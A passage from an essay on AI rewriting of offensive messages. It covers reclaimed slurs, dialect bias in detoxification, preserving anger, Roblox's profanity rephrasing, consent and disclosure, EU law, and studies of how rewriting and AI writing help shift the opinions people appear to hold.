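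Some of this failure may come from the labels. If six Black annotators barely agree about a set of posts, the majority label on many of them could easily have been different, and no model could match it reliably. But that disagreement doesn't explain WildGuard's result, which was to flag every reclaimed post as harmful. WildGuard's designers built it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so social media posts were an unfair test, but a platform that used it to moderate posts would treat all reclaimed speech as abuse. The audit covered models such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

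Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Results improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation system but got worse for Llama 3 and another model. For ShieldGemma, a Google system that estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy, they added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average estimate fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse.

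Another approach is to guess who is speaking. For a 2026 competition on reclaimed slurs, Tedeschini and Fasulo (*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, 2026) had a language model estimate from each user's tweet and profile how likely the user was to be LGBTQ+. They then used a model trained on these estimates to help decide whether a slur was reclaimed. Knowing who is speaking probably helps, since the annotators lacked that information. But such a system might classify a gay man who hasn't come out online as an outsider, and many people would object to a platform guessing their sexuality to decide which words they may use.

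Reclaimed words can also take on new meanings. One misogynistic slur means "amazing" in queer slang, especially about something feminine. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, tested two toxicity classifiers, which rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic. This result suggests that the classifiers treated the compliment as the ordinary insult. A program that recognised the slang could write "amazing", which would keep the praise but lose the sense of one insider talking to another. If the program didn't recognise it, it might delete the compliment or turn it into a remark about women.

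It is usually best to leave a reclaimed slur unchanged. If a platform doesn't allow the word, masking it with asterisks at least keeps the speaker's choice visible.

### Dialect

Queer slang overlaps with African-American English, as *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) points out, so a system that misreads one may well misread the other. Researchers found a related problem when they tried to stop language models from producing abuse. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text.

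One detoxification method increased perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-Aligned English. With another method, whose strength could be adjusted, it was about 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowd workers compared the models' continuations of tweets in the two dialects and found that those from detoxified models went off topic more when the tweet was in African-American English.

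Xu and colleagues blame the training data. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often label it toxic, and much abuse mentions minorities because it is aimed at them. A model can therefore learn to avoid the dialect and the names of minority groups along with the abuse.

GPT-2 is long obsolete, and steering a model's own output is a different task from rewriting somebody's message, but *ParaDetox* contains hints of the same problem. Its classifier selected only sentences that it classed as toxic with more than 80% confidence. One was a question about how students of colour can learn "in such a toxic environment of white supremacy". The workers found nothing toxic in it to remove, but a program without an "I can't rewrite" button might have deleted the reference to white supremacy.

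In one of Xu and colleagues' test prompts, the writer describes walking up to a man who was being disrespectful to a woman, and refers to him with a variant of the N-word. The matching prompt in White-Aligned English uses "this guy", which shows what a careful rewrite of dialect could look like. "This guy" is a much better substitute than "this Black person" because the story is about the man's behaviour, not his race. But the change still makes the writer sound like someone else, and it gains very little if nobody in the conversation objects to the original word.

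### Anger

Wang and colleagues begin with a customer who complains angrily about a slow delivery. A keyword filter blocks the message because it contains words like "trash" or "idiot". A rewriting model makes it so polite that the company's agent misunderstands how upset the customer is. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the abuse but keep the annoyance, so they built *ToxiRewriteCN*, a collection of Chinese messages paired with rewrites that do this.

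Removing hate speech and other unsuitable messages left 5,132 candidates. A language model drafted rewrites, with instructions to replace only the toxic parts and keep the emotional tone. Annotators accepted 482 drafts, corrected 1,085 and marked 709 of the originals as not toxic. They discarded the other 2,856 messages, more than half of the candidates, as too toxic. After a final review, 1,556 rewrites remained.

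Wang and colleagues then had 17 models rewrite these messages and used a classifier to sort the results into toxic, neutral and polite, with neutral as the target. The table shows rounded figures for five of the models.

| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 67% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 59% | 5% |
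| OpenAI o1 | 39% | 57% | 5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often default to overly polite rewrites. Their figures only partly support this, since 16 of the 17 models produced more rewrites that were still toxic than rewrites that were too polite. On single sentences, which are easier than conversations, GPT-4o did err more often towards politeness, with 15% of its rewrites too polite and 6% still toxic. Models that were rarely too polite, such as o1, tended to leave in more of the abuse.

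The neutral category may also make the models look better than they are. A flat sentence such as "The delivery took nine days" is neither toxic nor polite, so the classifier might count it as neutral even though it has lost the original's anger. The embedding scores for content did not help here, because they ranged only from about 92 to 96 out of 100 across all 17 models.

A small comparison gives more direct evidence. Annotators compared a neutral and a polite rewrite of each of 100 messages and chose the one that better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity. They chose the neutral rewrite 79 times.

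Chronis (2026), in *NLP as language ideology*, argues that detoxification neglects feeling because of how researchers define the task. They associate toxic language with emotion, and civil language with reason and with referring to things. Detoxification then preserves what a message refers to but neglects its poetic function, its expression of feeling, and its social-indexical function (what a way of speaking reveals about the speaker's identity and relationships). Chronis thinks this makes rational debate the model of good speech, potentially reinforces exclusionary norms of white maleness, and encourages online behaviour that is profitable for platforms.

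A *ParaDetox* pair illustrates the point about function. One person wrote, "my computer is broken and my phone too!! wtf is this devil sh\*t???" An accepted paraphrase is "Both my computer and phone are broken." It keeps the facts but loses the exasperation, the joke about the devil and the voice of someone typing to friends. Another worker added "So disappointed!", which expresses a feeling, but not quite the original one. Such pairs are not enough to establish who benefits from the rewriting. That would take evidence about how platforms use it.

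Whether losing the anger matters depends partly on what anger is for. In 2018 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that anger can be apt, meaning a fitting response to a real injustice, even when it makes things worse for the angry person. She says that telling victims of injustice to calm down because anger is counterproductive overlooks that anger is a way of appreciating how bad the injustice is. She thinks having to choose between justified anger and one's own interests is itself a kind of injustice.

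Defenders of civility can draw on the political philosopher John Rawls. As Oh and Downey describe his view, citizens who disagree owe one another a duty of civility, which includes listening, being fair-minded and making reasonable accommodations to each other's views. A defender could accept that a patient's fury at a hospital is apt and still say the nurse who opens the message is owed some consideration. The complaint also fails if the insults make her stop reading.

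Oh and Downey side with the critics of civility. They cite the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that elites set the rules of civil behaviour and use them to exclude everyone else. In their abortion data, Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by women and by supporters of abortion rights, though the study identified women automatically, which adds some uncertainty. The scores may be accurate, because those users may really have been ruder. Oh and Downey argue that people fighting for equality sometimes have good reason to be rude. A defender of civility could accept the finding and reject that argument.

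The two sides disagree less about rewriting than they first seem to. Rawls's duty, on this description, concerns how people listen and reason more than how they sound, so an angry letter can satisfy it by giving reasons, and a courteous letter doesn't if its writer ignores every reply. Srinivasan defends anger at an injustice, which a person can express without calling a nurse names.

Suppose the patient's son writes, "My mother lay on a f\*cking trolley for nine hours and you useless b\*stards did nothing." Rewriting this as "I would like to raise a concern about waiting times" makes it civil but nearly worthless. A better version is "My mother lay on a trolley for nine hours and you did nothing. It's a disgrace, and I am furious", which keeps the facts, the accusation and most of the force. As Potts would point out, the son is now partly describing his anger instead of venting it. He may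 feel the difference, but the hospital should still understand his complaint.

### Swearing for emphasis

An expletive that only adds emphasis is much easier to remove. In *ParaDetox*, "your comment just blew my f\*cking mind" became "your comment just blew my mind", which is still enthusiastic because "blew my mind" already expresses enthusiasm. "What exactly is your f\*cking problem here?" became "What exactly is your problem here?", which asks the same thing and keeps most of the hostility.

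Other pairs lose more of the meaning. In one, "I was f\*ckin bored as sh\*t" became "I was bored", which drops the intensity. "I was bored out of my mind" would have preserved it without the swearing. Most of what is lost when people clean up such messages is intensity they could have kept.

Swearing can convey something that clean wording can't. Among friends, it can be a sign of ease, and someone who suddenly stops may seem cold or annoyed. Removing the swear word from "you gotta admit that was f\*ckin hilarious though!" loses very little, because "gotta" and the exclamation mark keep the tone friendly. More would be lost if a program also corrected those, as some of the *ParaDetox* workers did when they fixed people's spelling and replaced their slang without being asked.

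## Who consents, and whose words they become

Someone who types "that was f\*ckin hilarious" may care little about the swear word but a great deal about a program removing it without asking. The same edit can help the writer, enforce a house rule or deceive someone, depending on who chooses the wording and who knows about the change. Most rewriting follows one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the wording | Does the author know? | Do readers know? |
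|---|---|---|---|
| A suggestion that the author may refuse | The author | Yes | Usually not |
| Automatic rewriting with notice | The platform | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic rewriting without notice | The platform | Perhaps not | No |
| Rewriting at a reader's request | The reader | Usually not | Only the reader who asked |

### Suggestions

In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 people in the United States who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In some chats, one partner had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the other partner's point, one acknowledged that people can reasonably hold different views, and one was simply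 more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit the message, or send the original.

Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions (1,798 of 2,742). The acceptance rate is less certain than it looks, because the analysis of tone covers "all 899" replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798. People whose partner had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing if their partner had received all four planned suggestions. The people using the assistant also became more respectful of opponents, but they didn't rate the conversation any better. The assistant had no effect on anyone's views about guns, and the researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months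 later.

Argyle and colleagues checked whether the suggestions had changed the topics of the messages, and found almost the same mix before and after. That is a much weaker test than checking whether each suggestion meant the same as the original. Their example of an acknowledging phrase is "I can see you care a lot about this issue." If a man typed "You people never listen" and sent that phrase instead, he would be saying something new, and perhaps something he didn't believe.

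But he would have chosen to say it. People send birthday cards with verses they didn't write, and recipients still take the good wishes as the sender's. The partner has slightly more reason to complain. If she doesn't know about the assistant, she may think he was being patient when he only had to click once. Still, he chose to be civil to her, which she couldn't assume if a platform had changed his message by itself.

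A suggestion has to be easy to refuse. If a large button sends the polite version and the original is two menus away, the commenter hasn't really been asked. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) propose a writing assistant that softens aggressive comments, and present it as an alternative to censoring speech. That description is fair only if people can decline the softer version.

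Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, make the user's role as author clearer with a browser extension that helps people write replies to hate speech. It produces text only when asked, and it doesn't scan pages or prompt people to respond. When users install it, they acknowledge that they are fully responsible for what they publish. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the model may occasionally produce toxic or invented material, so users would be wise to read the draft before posting it.

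### Who would use a moderating keyboard?

In the winter of 2021–22, Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues asked 18 people to design an imaginary phone keyboard that would react to toxic messages as someone typed them (*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, 2024). They held separate workshops for design researchers, experts on online abuse, volunteer moderators, and people who had sent toxic messages and regretted it.

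Participants thought the keyboard would suit some senders much better than others. Some people don't realise that an expression is offensive and might be glad to learn. Others lash out when they are hurt, and a pause could stop them sending something they would regret. But people also send abuse because they are bored, have an audience, or belong to an organised campaign, and a warning might encourage them. Moderators expected some users to compete for the highest toxicity score and post screenshots of it, so Warner and colleagues suggest not showing percentages. Users could also get around the keyboard by sending a voice note.

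A warning to the sender can make an insult worse for the recipient. If both people know that the keyboard flags abuse, the recipient may conclude that the sender saw the warning and sent the message anyway. That conclusion will often be right, but not when the keyboard has flagged a friendly use of a rude word, or has missed an insult and given no warning.

Because the keyboard was imaginary, these workshops can identify risks but not how common they would be. For a real system, Warner and colleagues cite an evaluation of the prompts that Twitter showed people before they posted potentially offensive tweets. Users deleted 9% of the tweets and revised 22%, so most apparently went out unchanged. A platform that leaves the decision to authors should therefore expect many offensive posts to remain.

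### Roblox

In March 2026 Roblox, a gaming platform with many young players, began rewriting profanity automatically. Its filter had previously replaced forbidden text with hash marks. In an example from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, a player tries to warn a friend by typing "Watch out! There's a fkng monster on your ahhh!" The friend sees only "###########" and misses the warning.

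Roblox's new system changes "Hurry tf up!" to "Hurry up!" According to GamesBeat's *Roblox rolls out real-time rephrasing feature for profanity*, it can remove the offending word or replace it with a milder one. Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the text was rephrased, and the sender sees what wasn't allowed. The feature works only in chat inside games, between players in similar age groups who have passed an age check, and their trusted contacts.

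Roblox doesn't rewrite everything offensive. According to its help page, its chat filter still blocks discriminatory speech and bullying. If "mudblood" were a real slur, the filter would presumably block it, not change it to "muggle-born". Roblox has therefore avoided many of the hardest cases by rewriting only swear words, which often just add emphasis. In some games marked as containing strong language, adults may be allowed to swear.

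A rewritten message still counts as a violation. Roblox first warns players who keep trying to swear, and may then block them temporarily, suspend them or ban them.

The company argues that rewriting keeps a game moving and teaches players the rules by example. It compares rewriting to a steering wheel and the old hash marks to a stop sign. A member of its Teen Council called rephrasing "a middle ground between player requests and necessary safety standards." In the long term, the company aims to stop using hash marks entirely.

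In 2025, before rephrasing existed, Roblox ran experiments with warnings and time-outs that reduced filtered messages by 5% and consequences from abuse reports by 6%. BriefGlance's *Roblox Deploys AI Chat Rephrasing Amidst Content Moderation Challenges* wrongly attributes these results to rephrasing and better filters, and describes the 6% as a reduction in abuse reports themselves. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public evaluation of rephrasing, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it changes what a player meant or whether it leads players to swear less.

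The main criticism concerns what others might do with the idea. Techdirt's *Roblox Rolls Out AI-Powered Real-Time Rephrasing Of Profanity Within Chat* accepts that parents may approve of the feature but calls it "a dangerous proof of concept". A government that wanted tighter control of speech could have social media posts rewritten to promote "social harmony", changing details of the content as well as the style. The new version might be visible only to other people, so the author would never find out.

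Roblox notifies everyone, which this covert system would not do, so the criticism doesn't show that Roblox has wronged its players. It is still a fair and serious warning about later systems, because once a system can rewrite messages in real time, which is the hard part, leaving out the notice is easy.

A parent commenting on the article objected more directly that children will learn that swearing at people has no consequences, because nobody sees it. Roblox could reply that suspensions will teach them otherwise, but that relies on punishing children for messages the company has already made harmless.

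### Changes that nobody can see

A Microsoft patent filing from late October 2026 describes a system closer to what Techdirt fears. TechSpot's *Microsoft patent filing describes AI that rewrites what people say in livestreams* (2026) explains that the system would detect certain words in a live broadcast and replace them with others chosen according to the viewer's age, location or native language. It could also remove pauses and filler words, censor profanity, replace words based on internet searches, and adjust the speaker's lip movements to match. The filing's claim covering these changes doesn't specify whether viewers would be told about them.

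Companies patent many ideas that they never sell. *Microsoft Gets Patent for Patently Offensive Audio Content* (Simpson, 2008) describes an earlier Microsoft patent for a system that censors broadcasts by making unwanted words inaudible or unintelligible. A listener may notice the gap this leaves. The newer system would fill the gap with a word the speaker never said and move his lips to match.

Suppose a politician calls her opponent "a lying b\*stard" in a live debate. One viewer hears those words, while another, who is 12, hears a filtered version, "a dishonest man". If they discuss the debate at school, each will think the other has misremembered it. If the politician doesn't know that the filtered version exists, she can't correct it.

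Under another claim in the same filing, which covers translation, the system would keep the original recording as a "ground truth". Viewers of a translated broadcast know that the speaker used different words, and the case for keeping the original is, if anything, stronger when viewers don't know.

### Rewriting for a reader who asks

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2025) presents DIY-MOD, a browser extension that changes only what its user sees. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, and the program blurs, rewrites or redraws matching parts of a post. One person who inspired the design had recently had a miscarriage and was distressed by a friend's pregnancy announcement, but didn't want to unfollow the friend. Another was recovering from binge-eating disorder and wanted to see his friends' posts without the food in them.

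The program marks every post it alters. Fifteen people tried it while browsing Reddit, and Rashed and Jahanbakhsh report that it gave them a greater sense of agency and safety. In a separate study, 12 participants chose the change the program selected over a close alternative about 79% of the time. Both studies are small and concern distressing subjects more than insults. They also measure what readers wanted, not what the people who wrote the posts thought.

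Rashed and Jahanbakhsh recognise that some authors may be pleased more people can read their posts, while others may feel that the program has distorted their voice. The researchers describe a tension between the author's right to express something and the reader's right to decide how to experience it.

The reader usually has the better claim here, because she knows she is reading an altered version and everyone else can still read the original. She is rather like someone who asks a friend to open an upsetting letter and tell her the gist. The writer of the letter can't insist that she read every word.

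The author's claim becomes stronger when the reader replies to the altered version, quotes it or reports it. The reader should be able to see the original with one click first. She also needs accurate information about threats. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that blocking an abuser makes it harder for a victim to monitor what he is planning. A filter that turned "I'm going to curse you tonight" into "I'm annoyed with you" would have the same drawback, and would be worse if the victim believed the altered message.

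This arrangement also depends on the reader having asked for it. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the profanity filter for live captions in Teams, its video-meeting program, would be off by default instead of on, citing accessibility and EU requirements. People who had already chosen a setting would keep it. With the filter on by default, a deaf employee who had never asked for filtering could have read a politer version of a meeting than her colleagues heard.

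### Misquoting the author

A politician makes a speechwriter's sentence her own when she reads it, accepts it and says it in public. An author who accepts a suggested rewrite does much the same. Automatic rewriting leaves out the acceptance, but the message still appears under the author's name, and readers will normally assume he chose the words. If he didn't, the platform has misquoted him to his readers.

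Rewording someone's message is hardly a serious wrong when "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!" It is more serious when a program adds something, such as a reason for the author's opinion of school uniforms, because his friends may then ask him to defend a reason he never gave. If the reason is a good one, he may get credit for an idea that wasn't his.

The person misled may also be the one the message was about. If a program rewrites all of Draco's insults to Hermione, it spares her some unpleasant reading but hides the evidence she needs to protect herself.

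A general notice helps only a little. If Hermione sees only that a program has rephrased Draco's message, she can't tell whether he wrote "that was f\*cking brilliant" or something vile about her. She may start to suspect friends who merely swear a lot. A notice such as "removed a swear word" or "removed an insult about you" would give her much more information without repeating the words. For insults, she should also be able to read the original.

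### Punishment for words nobody saw

Roblox can suspend a player for repeatedly swearing even if the other players saw only polite messages. This may seem unfair, but when swear words were replaced with hash marks, other players couldn't see them either, and those messages could still lead to penalties. If a rule forbids trying to swear, a player breaks it even when the filter works, just as a student can be punished for trying to cheat even when the teacher catches it in time.

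The punishment is harder to justify if its purpose is to protect other players, because the rewriting has already protected them. Roblox could answer that filters miss things, so players still need a reason to stop. That is a good argument for warnings and perhaps short time-outs, but a weaker one for banning someone whose messages all reached readers as "Hurry up!"

Mistakes also matter more when a rewritten message counts as a violation. Wrongly "correcting" a harmless word only irritates the player if nothing else happens, but he may eventually lose his account if the correction goes on his record. Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Tests New AI Chat Summaries to Improve Child Safety Online* (2026) mentions complaints on developer forums about false bans and overzealous automated penalties, though it doesn't connect them to rephrasing.

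Other players are poor witnesses in such a dispute because they never saw the original. The platform therefore needs to keep both versions and show them to the player if he appeals, so that he isn't punished for a sentence that a program wrote. Another commenter on Techdirt's article imagined a program turning a harmless remark about a country's leader into a threat, which then becomes the official record. This is far-fetched for Roblox, but keeping the original is an easy precaution against it.

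### Accepting the terms of service

A platform could argue that all its users agreed to rewriting when they accepted its terms of service. Newspaper practice gives this argument some support, since many papers reserve the right to edit readers' letters, and people who send letters know that the published version may be shorter or cleaner. Few of them feel misquoted when an editor corrects their grammar.

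But a person can agree to a rule without agreeing to every way of enforcing it. A Roblox player who accepts the ban on swearing has accepted that his message may be blocked, and perhaps that he may be suspended, but he hasn't obviously agreed to let the company write a different message and send it in his name. Someone who writes to a newspaper also has a fairly good idea of what editors do, while few people could predict how a language model will rewrite an angry paragraph.

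Many Roblox players are children. In a letter to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox said that in-game chat was off by default for children under nine and on by default from the age of nine, though parents could change the setting. A nine-year-old who clicks "accept" has probably not considered who the author of a rephrased sentence is. A parent can consent on the child's behalf, but a parent who has never opened the settings has not done so.

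Roblox has been testing AI summaries that give players in one age group a safe overview of a chat in another. According to Outlook Respawn, players can opt out of having their words included. When Roblox announced rephrasing, it promised "additional controls for users" in the future but didn't describe a way to opt out.

A one-time choice that takes a few seconds would make a player's consent much more convincing. The first time he swears, the program could ask whether to rephrase such messages, block them or let him correct them himself. He would still have to follow the rule against swearing, but he would have chosen how the program applied it to him.

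### Is blocking more respectful?

Blocking a message silences the author, but everybody can see that something is missing, and he can try again in his own words. Rewriting the message delivers at least part of what he wanted to say, but someone else chooses which part and can misquote him.

Neither blocking nor rewriting a message is more respectful in every case. The player with the monster behind him would rather have a slightly altered warning than a row of hash marks, and so would the friend who typed it. A woman who greets her friends with a reclaimed slur might well prefer a blocked message to a neutral one that makes her sound like a stranger. The patient's son who is furious with a hospital would probably want to write the polite version himself, because he knows which of his complaints matter most.

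When there is no time to ask the author, a reasonable test is whether they would almost certainly accept the change. Removing an expletive from an urgent message in a game usually passes, but changing an accusation, a joke or a description of a person often doesn't. When there is time, the platform can hold the message and suggest a change to the author, which avoids both silencing the author and misquoting them.

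Platforms can also block far too much. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. This prevents the platform from misquoting players there, but it also stops them from sending harmless messages in any language, such as warning a friend about a monster.

### What the law requires

Three areas of law bear on rewriting, but none of them was designed for it.

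Copyright law in most countries gives authors a right of integrity. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can object to changes to their work that would harm their honour or reputation. This right is unlikely to help whoever wrote "Hurry tf up!", which is too short and ordinary to count as a work. A poem or a long post might qualify, but its author would still have to show harm, which is difficult when the change makes him sound nicer. A satirist known for savage language would have a better case. In the United States, the federal right of integrity covers only certain works of visual art.

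The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict it for being illegal or against their terms. They must say which rule applies, whether they used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. The Act's examples of restrictions include removing content, disabling access to it and making it less visible, but not rewriting it. A court could reasonably treat a rewritten message as a removed one, since other people can no longer read the original. It is less clear whether the duty covers passing remarks in a game, because it applies to content that a service stores for its users. Companies must also give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their rules, such as a rule against swearing.

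The Act also requires terms of service to explain in clear language how a company moderates content, including its use of algorithms, so a brief mention of "automated content processing" deep in the document would not be enough. A service mainly for children, or mainly used by them, must explain its restrictions in a way that children can understand.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on disclosure, which were originally due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to comply. Companies that provide systems for generating text, sound or images must mark the output as artificial in a form that other programs can detect. Systems are exempt if they help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the material "or the semantics thereof". Removing an expletive probably falls under this exemption. Whether replacing "mudblood"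 with "muggle-born" does too depends on whether the insult is part of the word's meaning, which Hom and Williamson disagree about.

Hermione can't see a mark that only programs can detect. The Act does require that people be told about deepfakes, meaning artificial or altered images, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic. This would probably cover a livestream with replaced words and matching lip movements. For text, the equivalent duty covers only material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A broadcaster that changed one word of a politician's speech might therefore have to tell viewers, while a messaging service that rewrote Draco's whole message to Hermione would have no such duty under these rules.

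## What large-scale rewriting does to the picture of what people think

One rewritten message can mislead only its readers, but a platform that rewrites every abusive post can also mislead people about public opinion, which journalists, politicians and ordinary users judge partly by what they see online.

Suppose people post 1,000 messages about a new policy, 500 in favour and 500 against. 5% of the supporters' posts (25) and 20% of the opponents' posts (100) are abusive.

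| What the platform does | For | Against | Apparent support | Visible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Deletes abusive posts | 475 | 400 | 54% | 0% |
| Rewrites them and keeps every opinion | 500 | 500 | 50% | 0% |
| Rewrites them but loses the opinion in 40% of cases | 490 | 460 | 52% | 0% |

Deletion distorts which views people see. Accurate rewriting keeps the even split but makes a bitter argument look calm. It also hides that opponents were four times as likely to be abusive, which a politician planning a public meeting might want to know. In the last row, careless rewriting has left 50 posts that no longer take a side, most of them from opponents. This skews the count as well as hiding the hostility, though it skews the count less than deletion does.

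### Five million tweets

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, compared deleting and rewriting real posts. They started with about 400 million tweets from American accounts that other researchers had found by generating random account numbers. They excluded retweets and non-English tweets, then randomly sampled 5 million of those that a classifier labelled political. Google's Perspective API, which Oh and Downey tested on tweets about abortion, gave each tweet a toxicity score from 0 to 1. About 3% scored above 0.8, a common threshold for removal, and about 10% scored above 0.5.

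A language model then turned each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers. If each embedding is a point in space, the 5 million tweets form a cloud, and deleting some of them can move its centre or change its spread. Habibi and colleagues measured the change with the Bhattacharyya distance, which shows how little two clouds overlap. If the clouds have centres μ₁ and μ₂, their spreads are the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, and Σ is the average of the two matrices, the distance is

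D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)).

The first part grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become less alike. D is zero if nothing has changed. (The formula in the paper leaves out the logarithm, without which two identical clouds would be ½ apart.)

Deleting tweets at random had no effect on D. Deleting those that scored above 0.8 changed it about as much as deleting four randomly chosen topics out of 67, even though the four topics contained twice as many tweets. Deleting the high-scoring tweets removed insults to politicians most disproportionately, followed by tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. About 96% of the change was a reduction in the spread of the cloud, so the remaining tweets were more alike.

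Part of this change could simply be the loss of rude words, which would be harmless. To check, Habibi and colleagues removed from the embeddings the directions that separate toxic tweets from polite versions of the same tweets. Deletion still changed D substantially, though somewhat less than before, so it was removing subject matter as well as bad language.

For the comparison with deletion, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every tweet that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. It was instructed to make minimal changes and preserve the wording, content, style and tone. The rewrites lowered average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26, and their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.97. Replacing the toxic tweets with the rewrites changed D less than deleting the tweets did.

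The advantage grew as the threshold came down to include milder tweets. The most toxic tweets often contained little except insults, so rewriting them lost almost as much as deleting them. Rewriting distorted discussion of racism and the police most, and left discussion of education and voting largely unaffected. A statistical model also predicted slightly more likes and retweets for the rewritten tweets, though no Twitter users saw them.

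Habibi and colleagues conclude that rewriting eases the conflict between reducing abuse and preserving a range of opinion, but doesn't resolve it. They consider rewriting unsuitable for direct threats and defamation, and warn that users may find it intrusive or manipulative.

### What the distance cannot detect

GPT-4o-mini kept the main message of some tweets. One writer cursed the 60 million Americans who "voted for this racist hateful bullsh\*t". The rewrite uses the words "I strongly disagree with you" but still calls what they voted for racist and hateful.

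Two other examples in the paper are much worse. In one, someone tweeted that the Prophet Muhammad was a paedophile, a rapist and a murderer. In the rewrite, Muhammad "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones." The accusations are gone, and the writer now seems to be neutrally reporting what other people think. This tweet belongs in the last row of the table, among the posts that no longer take a side.

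Another writer sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" to Jews and then cursed them. The model replaced the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic" but left the thanks and a hashtag about Hitler, so the post would still offend a Jewish reader.

D can't detect such cases because it compares whole collections. If a program reversed every opinion in the example above, the 500 supporters would argue against the policy and the 500 opponents would argue for it. The cloud would look much the same, and D would stay close to zero, even though the program had misrepresented everyone. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows that content has changed but not where or why.

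The similarity of 0.97 does come from comparing each tweet with its own rewrite, but it has the weaknesses of embeddings described earlier. As Habibi and colleagues note when discussing another measure, features common to most texts strongly shape these embeddings, so even unrelated tweets may look fairly similar.

The simulation also assumes that people would keep writing the same tweets. Some users might become ruder if they knew a program would rewrite their tweets, and others might leave. Habibi and colleagues left out these reactions to isolate the immediate effect.

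### Opinions written with AI help

The closest experiments on how AI changes the opinions people express study writing help in general, not specifically the rewriting of abusive text. In the largest, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political proposals each. They rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participants edited it until they felt it reflected their opinion.

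Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

More than 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, they judged the writers of the AI-assisted versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry. They also thought these writers were better educated and richer. For most of the 29 qualities they rated, the ratings varied less among the AI-assisted paragraphs. Writers who seemed unsure of themselves in their own words were rated about 18 points more confident in the AI-assisted versions, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than three points.

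The distortion was smaller when the model had more information from the person. Across the 20 qualities rated on 100-point scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the person's level of agreement, and 4.8 points when it was given their whole paragraph and told to "rewrite" it. The second case, which is much closer to detoxification, still showed some distortion.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems opposite to Röttger and colleagues' but may not conflict with it. In the study, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and a randomly chosen 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. About half of this group relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. Some of the difference may be due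 to the kind of person who hands over an essay, because participants chose how much to use the model. The two results may also differ because Röttger and colleagues' models always started from an opinion that the writer had given them, while someone who asks for an essay on money and happiness may not have mentioned one.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested editing, which is more like detoxification. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using an expert's comments. Human revisions had changed the essays in small and varied ways, but the models' revisions changed them all in a similar direction. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready "until we can implement them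 efficiently", which made the objection firmer but its ending more hopeful.

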